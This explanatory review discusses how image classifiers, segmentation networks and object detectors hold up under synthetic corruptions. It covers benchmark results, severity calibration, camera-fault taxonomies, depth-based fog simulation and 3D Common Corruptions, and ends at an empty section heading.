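Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that better clean accuracy in image classifiers brought little gain in corruption robustness itself. For segmentation, however, Kamann and Rother reported that robustness rose with clean performance in most cases. As a check on this, the table gives a plain average of each network's 19 corruption scores from their Cityscapes tests. The networks above PSPNet in the table are all versions of DeepLabv3+.

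| Network | Clean mIoU | Average corrupted mIoU | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 40.2 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 42.9 | 34.2 |
| Xception-41 | 77.8 | 46.0 | 31.8 |
| Xception-65 | 78.4 | 46.2 | 32.2 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 37.2 | 41.6 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 41.7 | 39.2 |

Among DeepLabv3+ models, those with better backbones score higher on clean images and also tend to lose fewer points under corruption. In the 2019 detection study, by contrast, models with better backbones lost about as many points as those with worse ones.

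The pattern does not hold across different designs. PSPNet and Xception-71 score almost equally on clean images but differ by 9.6 points on corrupted ones. GSCNN, a network with a separate branch for object shapes, has the best clean score but scores well below Xception-71 under corruption. Its mIoU under Gaussian noise is 5.5, the lowest of the 12 networks. This is lower than the score of roughly 10 that Cordts and colleagues reported on Cityscapes for a fixed label map that ignores the image.

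However, GSCNN has the highest score of any network in fog (67.9) and frost (32.6), and under changes of brightness, contrast and saturation. Almost the entire gap between GSCNN and Xception-71 comes from the five noise types and lens distortion. On the other 13 corruptions, GSCNN averages 52.3 and Xception-71 averages 52.4.

Kamann and Rother noticed this limit. Among the designs other than DeepLabv3+, the rCD rose slightly with clean performance, much as Hendrycks and Dietterich had found for classifiers. The comparison across designs also mixes training methods, because Kamann and Rother trained every DeepLabv3+ version themselves but used published weights for most of the other networks. We can't tell how much of GSCNN's weakness comes from its architecture rather than its training.

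They speculated, without testing it, that Xception backbones may rely more on object shape and less on texture. Earlier research had linked this tendency to robustness in classifiers.

### Which parts of the network helped?

Kamann and Rother changed one part of DeepLabv3+ at a time, because comparing whole networks can't isolate the effect of a single component. They retrained each version on clean images, producing 102 models. The table gives some of the Cityscapes results for Xception-71.

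| Version | Clean | Gaussian noise | Intensity-dependent noise | Defocus blur | JPEG | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 78.6 | 14.9 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 40.2 | 64.1 |
| Without atrous convolution | 77.9 | 7.7 | 43.2 | 57.9 | 40.7 | 61.1 |
| Without long-range link | 77.9 | 13.9 | 49.9 | 63.2 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
| With Dense Prediction Cell | 78.8 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 59.4 | 32.0 | 64.0 |
| Without multi-scale module | 73.9 | 18.5 | 44.7 | 59.5 | 39.9 | 58.3 |

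#### Atrous convolution

An atrous convolution leaves gaps between the pixels it samples, so it covers a wider area than an ordinary convolution with the same number of weights. Replacing the atrous convolutions in the backbone with ordinary ones lowered Xception-71's score by only 0.7 points on clean images, but roughly halved it under Gaussian noise. At the lowest level of that noise, the score fell by 12.2 points for Xception-71 and 10.8 for ResNet-101.

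Atrous convolutions also helped against blur. With ResNet-101, removing them lowered the score under defocus blur from 56.3 to 52.5. Kamann and Rother explain that blur makes neighbouring pixels alike, so a filter that skips some of them gathers more information. They found no benefit on PASCAL VOC and attributed this difference to the small, distant objects in Cityscapes.

#### Long-range link

The long-range link passes early features from the backbone straight to the decoder. Its effect depends on both the backbone and the type of corruption. Without the link, ResNet-101's score under intensity-dependent noise fell from 39.9 to 30.3, but Xception-41's rose from 48.6 to 51.7. Early features contain finer detail but also more of the noise, which may be why removing the link helps some networks. For Xception-71, removing it improved the result under defocus blur and worsened it under JPEG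 compression.

#### Dense Prediction Cell

The Dense Prediction Cell is an alternative multi-scale module, found through an automated search for the architecture with the best score on clean images. With Xception-71, it had the highest clean score of the versions in the table, by 0.2 points. But it also halved the score under Gaussian noise and lowered it by 8.2 points under JPEG compression. Kamann and Rother concluded that such a search can overfit to clean images, and advised particular care with this module in low light and in safety-critical uses.

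Their explanation fits Xception-71 better than some other backbones. With ResNet-50, the same module raised the score under Gaussian noise from 6.5 to 10.7. The developers may have tuned the module to Xception-71, since they ran their search with that backbone. Kamann and Rother also raise this possibility.

The version without a multi-scale module is another exception to the rule that models that perform better on clean images are more robust. It has the lowest clean score in the table but the highest score under Gaussian noise.

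Large differences in this table are more reliable than small ones, because each of the 102 combinations of dataset, backbone and architecture was trained only once. A network retrained from a different random start could easily gain or lose a few tenths of a point. The effects were also smaller on ADE20K, where most changes to the architecture barely changed the average CD.

### What newer segmentation networks changed

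The segmentation half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* is a broader and more recent comparison of 76 trained models, including versions for Cityscapes, on the 15 test corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 3. As in the detection half, the main score is a model's worst result under any single corruption. The segmentation tests leave out the 3D corruptions that pushed detection scores close to zero, so the worst-case scores for the two tasks aren't comparable.

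Clean scores have risen faster than worst-case scores. Models that do better on clean images also tend to do better in the worst case, but there are clear exceptions. DeepLabV3, the predecessor of DeepLabv3+, generalises poorly. InternImage, a large network from 2023, does better than the other models, but its score still drops a lot under corruption. The findings reportedly stay the same when average scores are used instead of worst-case scores.

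Mask2Former scored better on clean images with a transformer backbone than with a convolutional one. As in the detection tests, architecture mattered more than size, and transformer backbones also generalised better.

InternImage complicates this conclusion. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* cites it among the transformer backbones, but it is a convolutional network built around deformable convolutions, which also helped Faster R-CNN in 2019. If the researchers also grouped it with transformers in their analysis, one of the strongest results credited to transformers came from a convolutional network.

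The detailed plots use ADE20K, which is not a driving dataset. The results are still relevant to street scenes because performance correlates strongly across the datasets, and because corruption scores for models trained on Cityscapes correlate with their scores on ACDC, a dataset of real driving in adverse conditions.

### Foundation models that segment on request

Foundation models learn from very large datasets and need little or no further training for many tasks. The best known for segmentation is Segment Anything (SAM), which outlines whatever object a user indicates with a point or a box. In *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models*, Schiappa, Azad and colleagues (2023) compared several such models with more specialised ones on 595,000 images, which they made by applying 17 corruptions at five severity levels to COCO and ADE20K.

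Their main measure is the share of its clean score that a model keeps under corruption, like rPC in detection. The table shows some of their results, with a dash where they reported none.

| Model | COCO, instance | COCO, semantic | ADE20K, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, ResNet-50 | 68% | 75% | 65% |
| Mask2Former, Swin-L | 81% | 92% | 87% |
| ODISE | 79% | 88% | 89% |
| Painter | 82% | 87% | 83% |
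| InternImage | 81% | – | 87% |
| SAM with a box detector | 81% | – | – |

Mask2Former, a specialised model, is about as robust as the foundation models when it uses the transformer backbone Swin-L. Replacing its ResNet-50 backbone with Swin-L raised the share of performance it kept under corruption by 13 to 22 percentage points, far more than the difference between Swin-L and any of the foundation models. Swin-L also makes the network about five times as large, so size may again explain part of the gain.

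ODISE's one clear advantage was that it kept 89% of its score on ADE20K without training on that dataset, while Mask2Former had trained on it. Painter kept the largest share of its score on COCO instance segmentation but had the lowest absolute accuracy.

All the models had trouble with blur and compression. In one example with the mildest JPEG compression, ODISE outlined a person correctly but also labelled the person as a handbag. SAM produces outlines without class labels, so Schiappa and colleagues paired it with detectors that supply labelled boxes. If the detector misses a pedestrian in a noisy image, SAM has no box to fill, so the score reflects the weaker of the two parts.

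Newer models such as SAM 3 accept a text description instead of a box. *ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used SAM 3 to segment aerial and satellite images without retraining it. The method chooses several descriptions for each class, such as different ways of describing a building, by checking how SAM 3 responds to them on unlabelled images. Its mIoU, averaged over eight datasets, was 57.3 on clean images and 54.7 under six families of corruption.

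The gap between this 2.6-point loss and the roughly 32 points that Xception-71 lost on Cityscapes doesn't show progress since 2019, because the images, classes, corruptions and corruption strengths all differ. Neither study of foundation models used driving images. To find out whether these models would handle corrupted driving scenes better, researchers would have to run them and DeepLabv3+ on the same corrupted Cityscapes images.

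## Do severity levels and labels keep their meaning on these tasks?

The ImageNet-C method assumes that labels stay correct after corruption and that a higher severity number means a stronger corruption. In object detection, the first assumption fails for at least one corruption type, elastic transformation. The second was already doubtful for classifiers, and Becker and colleagues have measured how far it fails on COCO images.

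### When the image moves and the boxes stay

The detection benchmarks keep the original boxes, so a box may no longer fit its object after an elastic transformation. Becker and colleagues warn that the resulting loss reflects both the image damage and this mismatch, but they don't separate the two effects.

A small calculation shows how costly the mismatch can be. Suppose the corruption moves a square object with sides of $w$ pixels by $d$ pixels to the right and $d$ pixels down, and the detector draws a perfect box around it in its new place. The IoU with the old box is

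$$IoU = \frac{(w-d)^2}{2w^2-(w-d)^2}$$

For a shift of 5 pixels in each direction, this gives:

| Side of the object | IoU with the old box | COCO thresholds passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 pixels | 0.91 | 9 |
| 100 pixels | 0.82 | 7 |
| 50 pixels | 0.68 | 4 |
| 20 pixels | 0.39 | 0 |

The detector made no mistake in any of these rows. For the smallest object, the evaluation still records two errors at every threshold, because it counts the detector's box as a false alarm and the old box as a missed object.

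Elastic transformation is one of 15 corruptions, so the mismatch has a limited effect on the overall score. If it lowered a detector's AP by 9 points at every severity level, the detector's mPC would fall by 0.6 points. That is small compared with the 18 points that Faster R-CNN lost on COCO-C, but about as large as some reported improvements. The error also affects all detectors, so it should distort rankings less than absolute scores. Detectors such as Cascade R-CNN, whose strength is accurate boxes, would be an exception, because their accuracy doesn't raise their scores when the labels are in the wrong place.

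When Kamann and Rother simulated lens distortion for segmentation, they warped the label maps along with the images so that the labels still matched. Under this distortion, the six versions of DeepLabv3+ lost between 4.8 and 7.6 mIoU points, while the six networks of other designs lost between 29.7 and 38.2. Misplaced labels can't explain that gap, but differences in training might explain some of it, since DeepLabv3+ was trained on randomly rescaled images.

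The same repair would work for detection. COCO includes an outline of each object, so a program could apply the elastic shift to the outline and draw a new box around it. Moving only the corners of the old box would not be enough, because the shift also bends the box's sides.

Strong noise, blur or pixelation can also erase a small object completely. The label still correctly describes the original scene, but neither a detector nor a person could find the object in the image. Part of the loss at high severity may therefore be unavoidable, and AP doesn't distinguish it from the failures that worried Michaelis and colleagues, such as a detector missing objects that a person can still see clearly in snow.

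### How strong is severity 3?

To find out what the severity numbers mean, Becker and colleagues compared corrupted COCO images with their clean originals, using three standard measures:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average squared pixel error in decibels (dB). A lower value means more damage.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the two images. Identical images score 1.
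- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. A higher value means a bigger difference.

For brightness values between 0 and 1, PSNR is

$$PSNR = -10\log_{10}(MSE)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. A drop of 6 dB doubles the typical pixel error. The table lists PSNR in dB for eight of the corruptions.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
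|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Impulse noise | 20.0 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Pixelation | 27.7 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 24.1 | 23.5 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

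At severity 3, Gaussian noise gives a PSNR of 15.8 dB and JPEG compression gives 26.7 dB, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 16% and 5% of the brightness range. Even the strongest JPEG compression changes pixels less than the weakest Gaussian noise.

The steps between levels are uneven too. From severity 1 to 5, PSNR falls by almost 12 dB for Gaussian noise but by only about 2 dB for fog. The five fog levels are nearly the same in pixel error, although LPIPS rises from 0.21 to 0.40.

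For some corruptions, the levels are out of order. Elastic transformation is much stronger at severity 2 (PSNR 12.8 dB) than at severity 3 (18.7 dB), and SSIM and LPIPS show the same reversal. Becker and colleagues note that some lower levels of this corruption shift the whole image further than higher ones. The labels may therefore be most misaligned with the image at the levels that are supposed to be mild. PSNR compares pixels at the same coordinates, so a shift lowers it even when the content is intact. Frost and frosted-glass blur have smaller reversals, with severity 3 stronger than severity 4.

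These irregularities matter most for tests that use a single severity level. DetecBench evaluates detectors only at severity 3, which is the mildest of the five elastic transformation settings on all three measures.

### Does a bigger pixel change cause a bigger loss?

If pixel error predicted how much a detector's score drops, researchers could correct for uneven severity by matching PSNR. Michaelis and colleagues tested a closely related idea in 2019. For each corruption in PASCAL-C, they compared the root mean square error (RMSE) of the pixels with the share of its clean score that Faster R-CNN kept.

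Contrary to expectation, corruptions that changed pixels more tended to do slightly less harm, though the correlation was weak ($r = 0.45$). The correlation with SSIM was also weak ($r = 0.48$) but in the expected direction, with more similar images giving better results. Each measure accounts for less than a quarter of the variation between corruptions ($r^2 < 0.25$). With only 15 corruption types, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so neither result is firm evidence of a relationship.

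Their explanation for the odd direction is that fog and brightness change the whole image but leave local structure alone, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels and does drastic harm. Take a uniformly grey image with a brightness of 0.5. Making every pixel brighter by 0.2 gives a PSNR of 14 dB, but the difference between neighbouring pixels stays the same, so edges and textures survive. Turning a random 4% of the pixels black or white gives a PSNR of 20 dB, which is only half the typical error. But the first layer of a ResNet looks at windows of 7 × 7 pixels. The chance that a window contains at least one spoiled pixel is

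$$1 - 0.96^{49} \approx 0.86$$

Most of the network's first measurements therefore include a false edge. These two PSNR values are close to those Becker and colleagues measured for fog and impulse noise at severity 1.

The contrast weakens at higher severity levels. At severity 5, impulse noise changes the image more than fog does even by PSNR (10.4 dB against 11.8 dB). The general pattern also appears in camouflaged object detection, where Sayem found that detectors were much more sensitive to blur and noise than to changes in brightness or colour.

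How harmful a corruption is also depends on the detector. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, 2024) tested models that find objects from a text description. The table combines two of these detectors' AP scores on COCO-C with PSNR values from Becker and colleagues. The PSNR values are only approximate here because each study ran its own corruption code.

| Images | PSNR | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World |
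|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 26.4 | 39.3 |
| Pixelation, severity 2 | 26.8 dB | 24.3 | 13.5 |
| Contrast, severity 2 | 15.6 dB | 19.5 | 21.8 |
| Pixelation, severity 5 | 23.5 dB | 8.5 | 0.6 |

At severity 2, reduced contrast changes the pixels far more than pixelation does. It also lowered OWL-ViT's accuracy more, but YOLO-World lost much more accuracy from pixelation. At severity 5, pixelation reduced YOLO-World's accuracy to almost zero, even though it changed the pixels less than the weakest Gaussian noise did. No single measure of image damage can rank these two corruptions correctly for both detectors.

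### Which kinds of damage are missing?

Strength is only one part of what a benchmark needs to specify. Becker and colleagues also classify every corruption by its cause and its visible effect. The cause is the stage at which the problem arises:

- the environment, such as fog or dirt;
- the sensor and lens;
- the image processing that turns raw sensor data into a picture, including compression;
- the transfer of data through the rest of the system.

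The effect is what a viewer would notice in the picture, such as noise, blur or a colour change. Separating the effect from its cause helps because different causes can produce similar pictures. Blur from a badly focused lens varies with distance, blur from motion depends on exposure time and how the camera moves, and blur from image processing is often the same across the whole picture.

Combining causes and effects gives 12 groups. Their benchmark, COCO-Degradation, includes three families of corruptions, and each family leaves three groups empty.

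| Family | Operators | Groups without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C style | 19 | Obstruction, system and transfer faults, video faults |
| Image-quality distortions | 24 | Weather, system and transfer faults, video faults |
| Camera and system faults | 16 | Resolution, compression, geometry |

The second family comes from research on how people judge picture quality, so its designers spaced the levels by visible difference. The third comes from Liu and colleagues (2024), who started from parts of a camera that can break. Their project page, *real word corruptions*, sorts the faults into three types:

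- Camera damage covers fog, an obstructed lens, a faulty focus motor and damage to two kinds of image sensor.
- Image-processor damage includes wrong white balance, wrong gamma correction and failed correction of dead pixels.
- Board-level damage covers failures of synchronisation, memory and the cable harness that carries the image.

#### What the camera faults add

According to Becker and colleagues, camera and system faults cause abrupt failures that the usual operators don't represent well. A broken cable or memory chip can ruin an image after the lens and sensor have captured it correctly, and nothing in ImageNet-C resembles that. The measured pixel error from a harness fault grows tenfold between severity 1 (32.9 dB, an error of about 2%) and severity 5 (12.9 dB). The error from Gaussian noise grows about fourfold over the same range.

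Liu and colleagues ran twelve detectors on corrupted versions of COCO and the driving dataset BDD100K. They averaged each detector's error over five severity levels and both datasets (see *systematic evaluation results*). Faults that change colours were especially harmful. The 15 test corruptions of ImageNet-C would not have revealed this, because saturation, the only operator that mainly affects colour, is in the validation set.

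Like the earlier results, that one needs to be checked for differences in corruption strength. Becker and colleagues measured a PSNR of 11.6 dB for a colour-space conversion fault at severity 3, which makes it stronger than Gaussian noise at that level. They measured 28.9 dB for a white-balance fault, which hardly changes the image. Some colour faults may therefore do a lot of harm because they are strong, not because detectors depend on colour.

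Basing corruptions on real hardware does not produce an orderly severity scale either. The gamma fault goes from 14.5 dB at severity 1 to 29.8 dB at severity 2, probably because the setting passes close to its correct value as it moves from too low to too high. The broken-sensor fault stays at 19.1 dB at all five levels.

In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci identified how a car's camera can fail and what is known about preventing or limiting the effects. They then simulated the failed images and ran six object detectors on them. Because they started from a list of failures rather than a set of image filters, vehicle engineers can more easily connect a bad result to a part that someone could monitor or replace.

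#### What remains untested

These tests use single photographs from COCO, so they can't show flicker, dropped frames or a camera that keeps losing focus. The main experiments apply one corruption at a time, whereas an image of a dark, wet road can have noise, motion blur and compression together. The order matters in such combinations because blur smooths away noise applied before it but not noise added afterwards. The software that accompanies COCO-Degradation supports chains of corruptions, and Becker and colleagues ask anyone who uses them to report the order.

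#### A caution about comparing the families

Becker and colleagues attribute the greater harm done by the ImageNet-C operators to their purpose, which is to disrupt recognition, while the image-quality operators are meant to cover visible differences in quality. But their measurements suggest that part of the gap arose because five of the 24 image-quality operators, including impulse noise and colour shift, caused no change that the three measures could detect at any level. Both operators meant to represent obstruction are among the five, so the image-quality family effectively included no obstruction.

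Other entries look wrong in the opposite direction. JPEG compression in this family has a PSNR of 4.9 dB at severity 1, a pixel error of more than half the brightness range, which ordinary compression doesn't cause. The SSIM values also seem to be on different scales in different families. A blur with a PSNR of about 21 dB has an SSIM loss of 0.032 in one family and 0.393 in another. Comparisons within the ImageNet-C family are therefore safer than comparisons between families.

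### Which flaws can calibration repair?

Calibration means choosing severity levels by measured damage instead of by the number in the code. It works well when two operators alter the image in a similar way. For example, both the ImageNet-C and image-quality families include "Gaussian blur". The ImageNet-C version has a PSNR of 27.5 dB and an LPIPS of 0.171 at severity 1. The other version leaves the image unchanged at severity 1 and reaches nearly the same values, 27.4 dB and 0.161, at severity 3. Matching the levels by PSNR therefore gives similar LPIPS values too.

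Becker and colleagues released software that automates this matching. It first measures each level of an operator on a small set of images. When a user asks for a certain strength, it picks the closest level. This can put levels in the right order and expose operators that do nothing.

But the closest level may not be very close. JPEG compression at severity 3 has a PSNR of 26.7 dB, while the weakest available Gaussian noise has 22.3 dB. If we ignore pixels that hit the limits of the brightness range, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a PSNR of $-20\log_{10}\sigma$. A new setting with $\sigma$ of about 0.046 would therefore match the JPEG level, compared with 0.08 at the current severity 1.

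Different kinds of damage are harder to match. At severity 3, fog is stronger than Gaussian noise by PSNR (12.3 dB against 15.8 dB) but weaker by LPIPS (0.31 against 0.51). Matching them on one measure would widen the gap on the other. The same compromise applies to 3D Common Corruptions, which sets its levels by SSIM. Becker and colleagues therefore use their measurements to describe the images and do not claim that equal values mean equal difficulty for a detector.

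Benchmarks could also calibrate severity by how much performance a reference model loses, much as ImageNet-C divides a model's errors by AlexNet's. This equalises difficulty only for the reference model. If OWL-ViT were the reference, pixelation at severity 2 would count as mild, although YOLO-World loses about two thirds of its AP at that level.

No calibration can move a misplaced box back onto its object, correct fog that was added without regard to distance, add a missing type of camera fault, or show how often a condition occurs on the road. The three measures also need a clean original for comparison, which doesn't exist for a photograph taken in real fog. Measures that estimate quality from a single image could help there, but they would put real and synthetic images on a different scale from the one described here.

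### Does a stress test have to look natural?

Mao (2023) objects in *COCO-O* that it remains unclear whether synthetic corruptions approximate real situations. Many of these corruptions don't look like anything a car's camera would record.

Defenders can reply that a stress test doesn't have to look natural. Since nobody can foresee every condition, it is useful to know how a detector reacts to changes it has never seen. For example, YOLO-World's accuracy collapses under pixelation. Cars will rarely encounter pixelation on the road, but the result reveals a strong dependence on fine detail that can't be inferred from the clean score of 39.3 AP. An engineer could check whether distance, a cheap lens or a low-resolution camera causes the same failure.

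This is a good argument for using artificial images, but it doesn't justify wrong labels. When an elastic transformation moves an object, the benchmark marks a detector as having failed even if it correctly finds the object's new position.

The defence also supports comparing detectors on the same corruption better than comparing one detector across corruptions. Under the strongest pixelation, OWL-ViT scored 8.5 AP and YOLO-World scored 0.6. That comparison is meaningful without a severity scale because both detectors were tested on the same corruption at the same setting. A claim that a detector is "more robust to JPEG compression than to noise" depends on such a scale.

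## What changes when corruptions follow the geometry of the scene?

Fog thickens with distance, so a program that adds realistic fog needs the distance to each object. Recalibrating severity levels can't produce this effect. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) introduced 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC), a benchmark with 20 types of corruption, 17 of which use the depth or shape of the scene. The effect of these 17 on a pixel depends on where the surface shown in that pixel lies. Kar and colleagues argued that these corruptions are more likely to occur in the real world than those of ImageNet-C, and that they reveal failures that ImageNet-C misses.

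### What each corruption needs as input

| Input | Corruptions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | Low-light noise, ISO noise, colour quantisation | 3 |
| Image and depth map | Near focus, far focus; two kinds of motion blur; fog; two kinds of video compression, transmission errors | 8 |
| 3D mesh | Flash, shadow, multiple lights; field of view, camera roll, camera pitch, view jitter; occlusion, scale | 9 |

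A depth map stores the distance of every visible pixel but has no information about surfaces hidden from the camera. A mesh models the surfaces of the whole scene with small polygons, so a graphics program can render it under different lighting or from another viewpoint. Occlusion and scale corruptions require a mesh whose objects are also labelled.

Depth is much easier to obtain than a mesh. Kar and colleagues used MiDaS, a neural network that estimates depth from a single photograph, to add fog and focus blur to images from ImageNet and COCO. But if a street dataset has only photographs and depth maps, researchers can apply at most 11 of the 20 corruptions to it, and cannot apply those that change lighting, viewpoint or occlusion.

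A labelled mesh also avoids the problem that elastic transformation causes in detection, because when the virtual camera moves, the program can render both the image and the correct labels from the new viewpoint.

The three image-only corruptions imitate sensor limits. Low-light noise darkens the picture before adding noise, ISO noise varies the noise that comes from the electronics, and colour quantisation stores each colour with fewer bits. For the video corruptions, the program turns one image into a short video by moving a virtual camera. It then compresses the video or simulates a faulty transmission, and keeps a single damaged frame.

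### How the program creates blur, shadows and occlusion

ImageNet-C's defocus operator applies the same blur everywhere. The 3DCC version splits the scene into layers by depth and picks a near or far region to keep sharp. It then blurs each layer according to its distance from that region and blends the layers into one image.

Whether blur that affects only the foreground or the background is realistic depends on the camera. A 6 mm f/2 lens on a sensor with 3-micrometre pixels can keep everything from 3 metres to the horizon sharp to within about a pixel. A car camera like this would rarely produce such blur unless its focus was faulty.

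For motion blur, the program uses depth to turn the image into a cloud of coloured points, then renders the cloud from several positions along a virtual camera's short path. These views expose areas that the original photograph did not show, so an inpainting method fills the gaps before the program combines the views. The camera moves mainly across the image plane in one version and mainly along the viewing direction in the other.

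When motion blur follows the geometry of the scene, near objects smear more than distant ones. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and its camera exposes each image for a hundredth of a second, so the camera moves forward 15 cm. An object 500 pixels from the image centre smears over about 15 pixels if it is 5 metres away, but only 1.5 pixels if it is 50 metres away. ImageNet-C gives both the same streak. That is a reasonable approximation when vibration rotates the camera, because rotation shifts near and far objects about equally.

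The three lighting corruptions use Blender, a 3D graphics program, to place new lamps in the mesh and calculate how they light it. Flash puts a lamp at the camera, shadow puts one outside the camera's view, and the third uses several lamps of different brightness.

For occlusion, the program selects an object and looks for viewpoints from which something else partly hides it. Earlier tests simply covered random patches of the image. Because the mesh contains the whole object, the program can also measure how much of it is hidden:

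$$\text{occlusion ratio} = \frac{\text{hidden pixels}}{\text{hidden pixels} + \text{visible pixels}}$$

### Fog that thickens with distance

The fog corruption uses a standard optical model:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $I$ is the foggy image at pixel $x$, $R$ is the clear image, $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself (the atmospheric light), and $d$ is the distance to the surface. The transmission $t$ is the share of light from the surface that reaches the camera, and $\beta$ sets how thick the fog is. Two surfaces at the same distance have the same $t$, so fog shrinks the brightness difference between them, and therefore the local contrast, to $t$ times its original size.

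The table shows the results for $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, with a dark car of brightness 0.1 in fog of brightness 0.9. The last column gives the contrast that remains under ImageNet-C's fog at severity 1.

| Distance | Transmission $t$ | Brightness of the dark car | Contrast kept by the flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.82 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.61 | 40% |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 0.79 | 40% |

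At 100 metres the car is almost as bright as the fog around it. The flat overlay matches this fog only at about 46 metres. It removes about three times too much contrast at 10 metres and leaves about three times too much at 100 metres. The overlay therefore makes near objects unrealistically hard to detect and distant objects, which real fog hides first, unrealistically easy.

The depth-based model also simplifies fog. It assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that $A$ is constant, which is generally true only by day. Real fog can drift in patches, and ImageNet-C's cloud pattern is at least uneven.

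### How Foggy Cityscapes was made

Years before 3DCC, *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) presented Foggy Cityscapes, which adds depth-based fog to driving images from Cityscapes. Cityscapes was suitable because two side-by-side cameras recorded each scene. The nearer an object is, the more its position differs between the left and right images, so this difference (the disparity) gives its distance.

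The depth maps calculated from these image pairs have large holes and serious errors, which would produce patches of wrong fog. Most of the pipeline repairs them:

1. Calculate a raw depth map from the disparity. Discard values where the supposedly matching points in the two images differ clearly in colour.
2. Divide the left image into about 2,000 small regions of similar colour and treat each as a flat surface. Fit a plane to every region in which at least 20 pixels, and at least 60% of all its pixels, have valid depth.
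3. Give each remaining region the plane of a reliable region that is nearby and similar in colour.
4. Use the planes to fill holes and replace values that are more than 50 metres off.
5. Convert depth into distance from the camera and calculate the transmission.
6. Smooth the transmission with a filter that follows edges in the photograph, so that the fog can change abruptly at the outline of a car.

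The program estimates the brightness of the fog from a pixel in the photograph, which sometimes fails because the pixel it picks is not sky. Hard shadows in sunny scenes also look wrong in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected overcast scenes in which the chosen pixel was sky, which left 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images. They also added fog to 20,000 coarsely labelled images without this selection. Adding fog doesn't move any objects, so the original labels remain valid.

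Each scene exists in five densities. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which transmission falls to 5%, which is $2.996/\beta$.

| $\beta$ per metre | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 600 m | 300 m | 150 m | 100 m | 50 m |

These settings have a physical meaning, unlike a severity level from 1 to 5. An engineer can compare a visibility of 150 metres with weather records for the roads where a car will drive.

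#### Does better depth make better fog?

Sakaridis and colleagues also collected 101 real photographs of foggy roads and used them to compare versions of the simulation. They trained a segmentation network, Dilation10, on each version and tested it on the real fog. The original network had an mIoU of 34.9. Training on fog made from crudely filled depth maps raised it to 36.2, and the full method raised it to 37.8. Leaving out only the edge-following filter gave 36.8.

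More careful geometry therefore produced fog that was more useful for training. With a constant learning rate, the full method still scored above the other two versions, but all three scored below the original network. The comparison included no flat overlay, so it doesn't measure how much depth itself contributes.

Later versions refined the same pipeline. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) used Cityscapes' semantic labels to guide the filter and added 16 labelled scenes of dense real fog. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) again evaluated the simulation by how networks trained on it performed in real fog.

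### What did 3D Common Corruptions find?

To make the results comparable with ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues matched severity levels by structural similarity (SSIM). If a corruption had a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they adjusted each level until its average SSIM matched the counterpart's. They kept the other corruptions in a similar range. The 3D levels therefore follow ImageNet-C's steps, and a fog level doesn't correspond to a fixed visibility, unlike in Foggy Cityscapes.

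This matters because the starter dataset consists of indoor scenes. Kar and colleagues built it by applying 14 corruptions at five levels to 16,000 images from Taskonomy, a collection of scanned buildings, which gave 1.12 million images. For the six corruptions that change the viewpoint or an object's visibility, they rendered another 32,000 images from Replica, a set of detailed indoor models. Fog that halves the contrast of a wall 5 metres away needs a $\beta$ of about 0.14 per metre. On a road, the same fog would limit visibility to 22 metres, less than half the visibility in the thickest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, so a result at a given fog level indoors can't be carried over to driving.

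#### Surface normals and depth

The main tests covered depth estimation and surface normals, the directions that visible surfaces face. The table gives average errors for surface normals, multiplied by 100; lower is better. UNet is a convolutional network, DPT is a transformer, and Omnidata is a larger and more varied training dataset than Taskonomy.

| Network and training data | Error on ImageNet-C corruptions | Error on 3DCC |
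|---|---|---|
| UNet, Taskonomy | 8.15 | 7.08 |
| DPT, Taskonomy | 7.47 | 6.89 |
| DPT, Omnidata | 6.43 | 6.13 |
| DPT, Omnidata and ImageNet-C corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 |

For the first three networks, the 3D corruptions did slightly less harm than the 2D ones. They did more harm only after training on the 2D corruptions, which lowered the 2D error by 0.65 but the 3D error by just 0.19. Only part of what the network learned from the 2D corruptions helped with the geometry-aware ones. Adding 3D corruptions to the training data reduced both errors further.

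Switching from UNet to DPT helped much less than switching from Taskonomy to Omnidata. Several robustness methods, including style augmentation and adversarial training, also helped in the tests of surface normals and depth, but errors stayed far higher than on clean images.

#### Objects behind other objects

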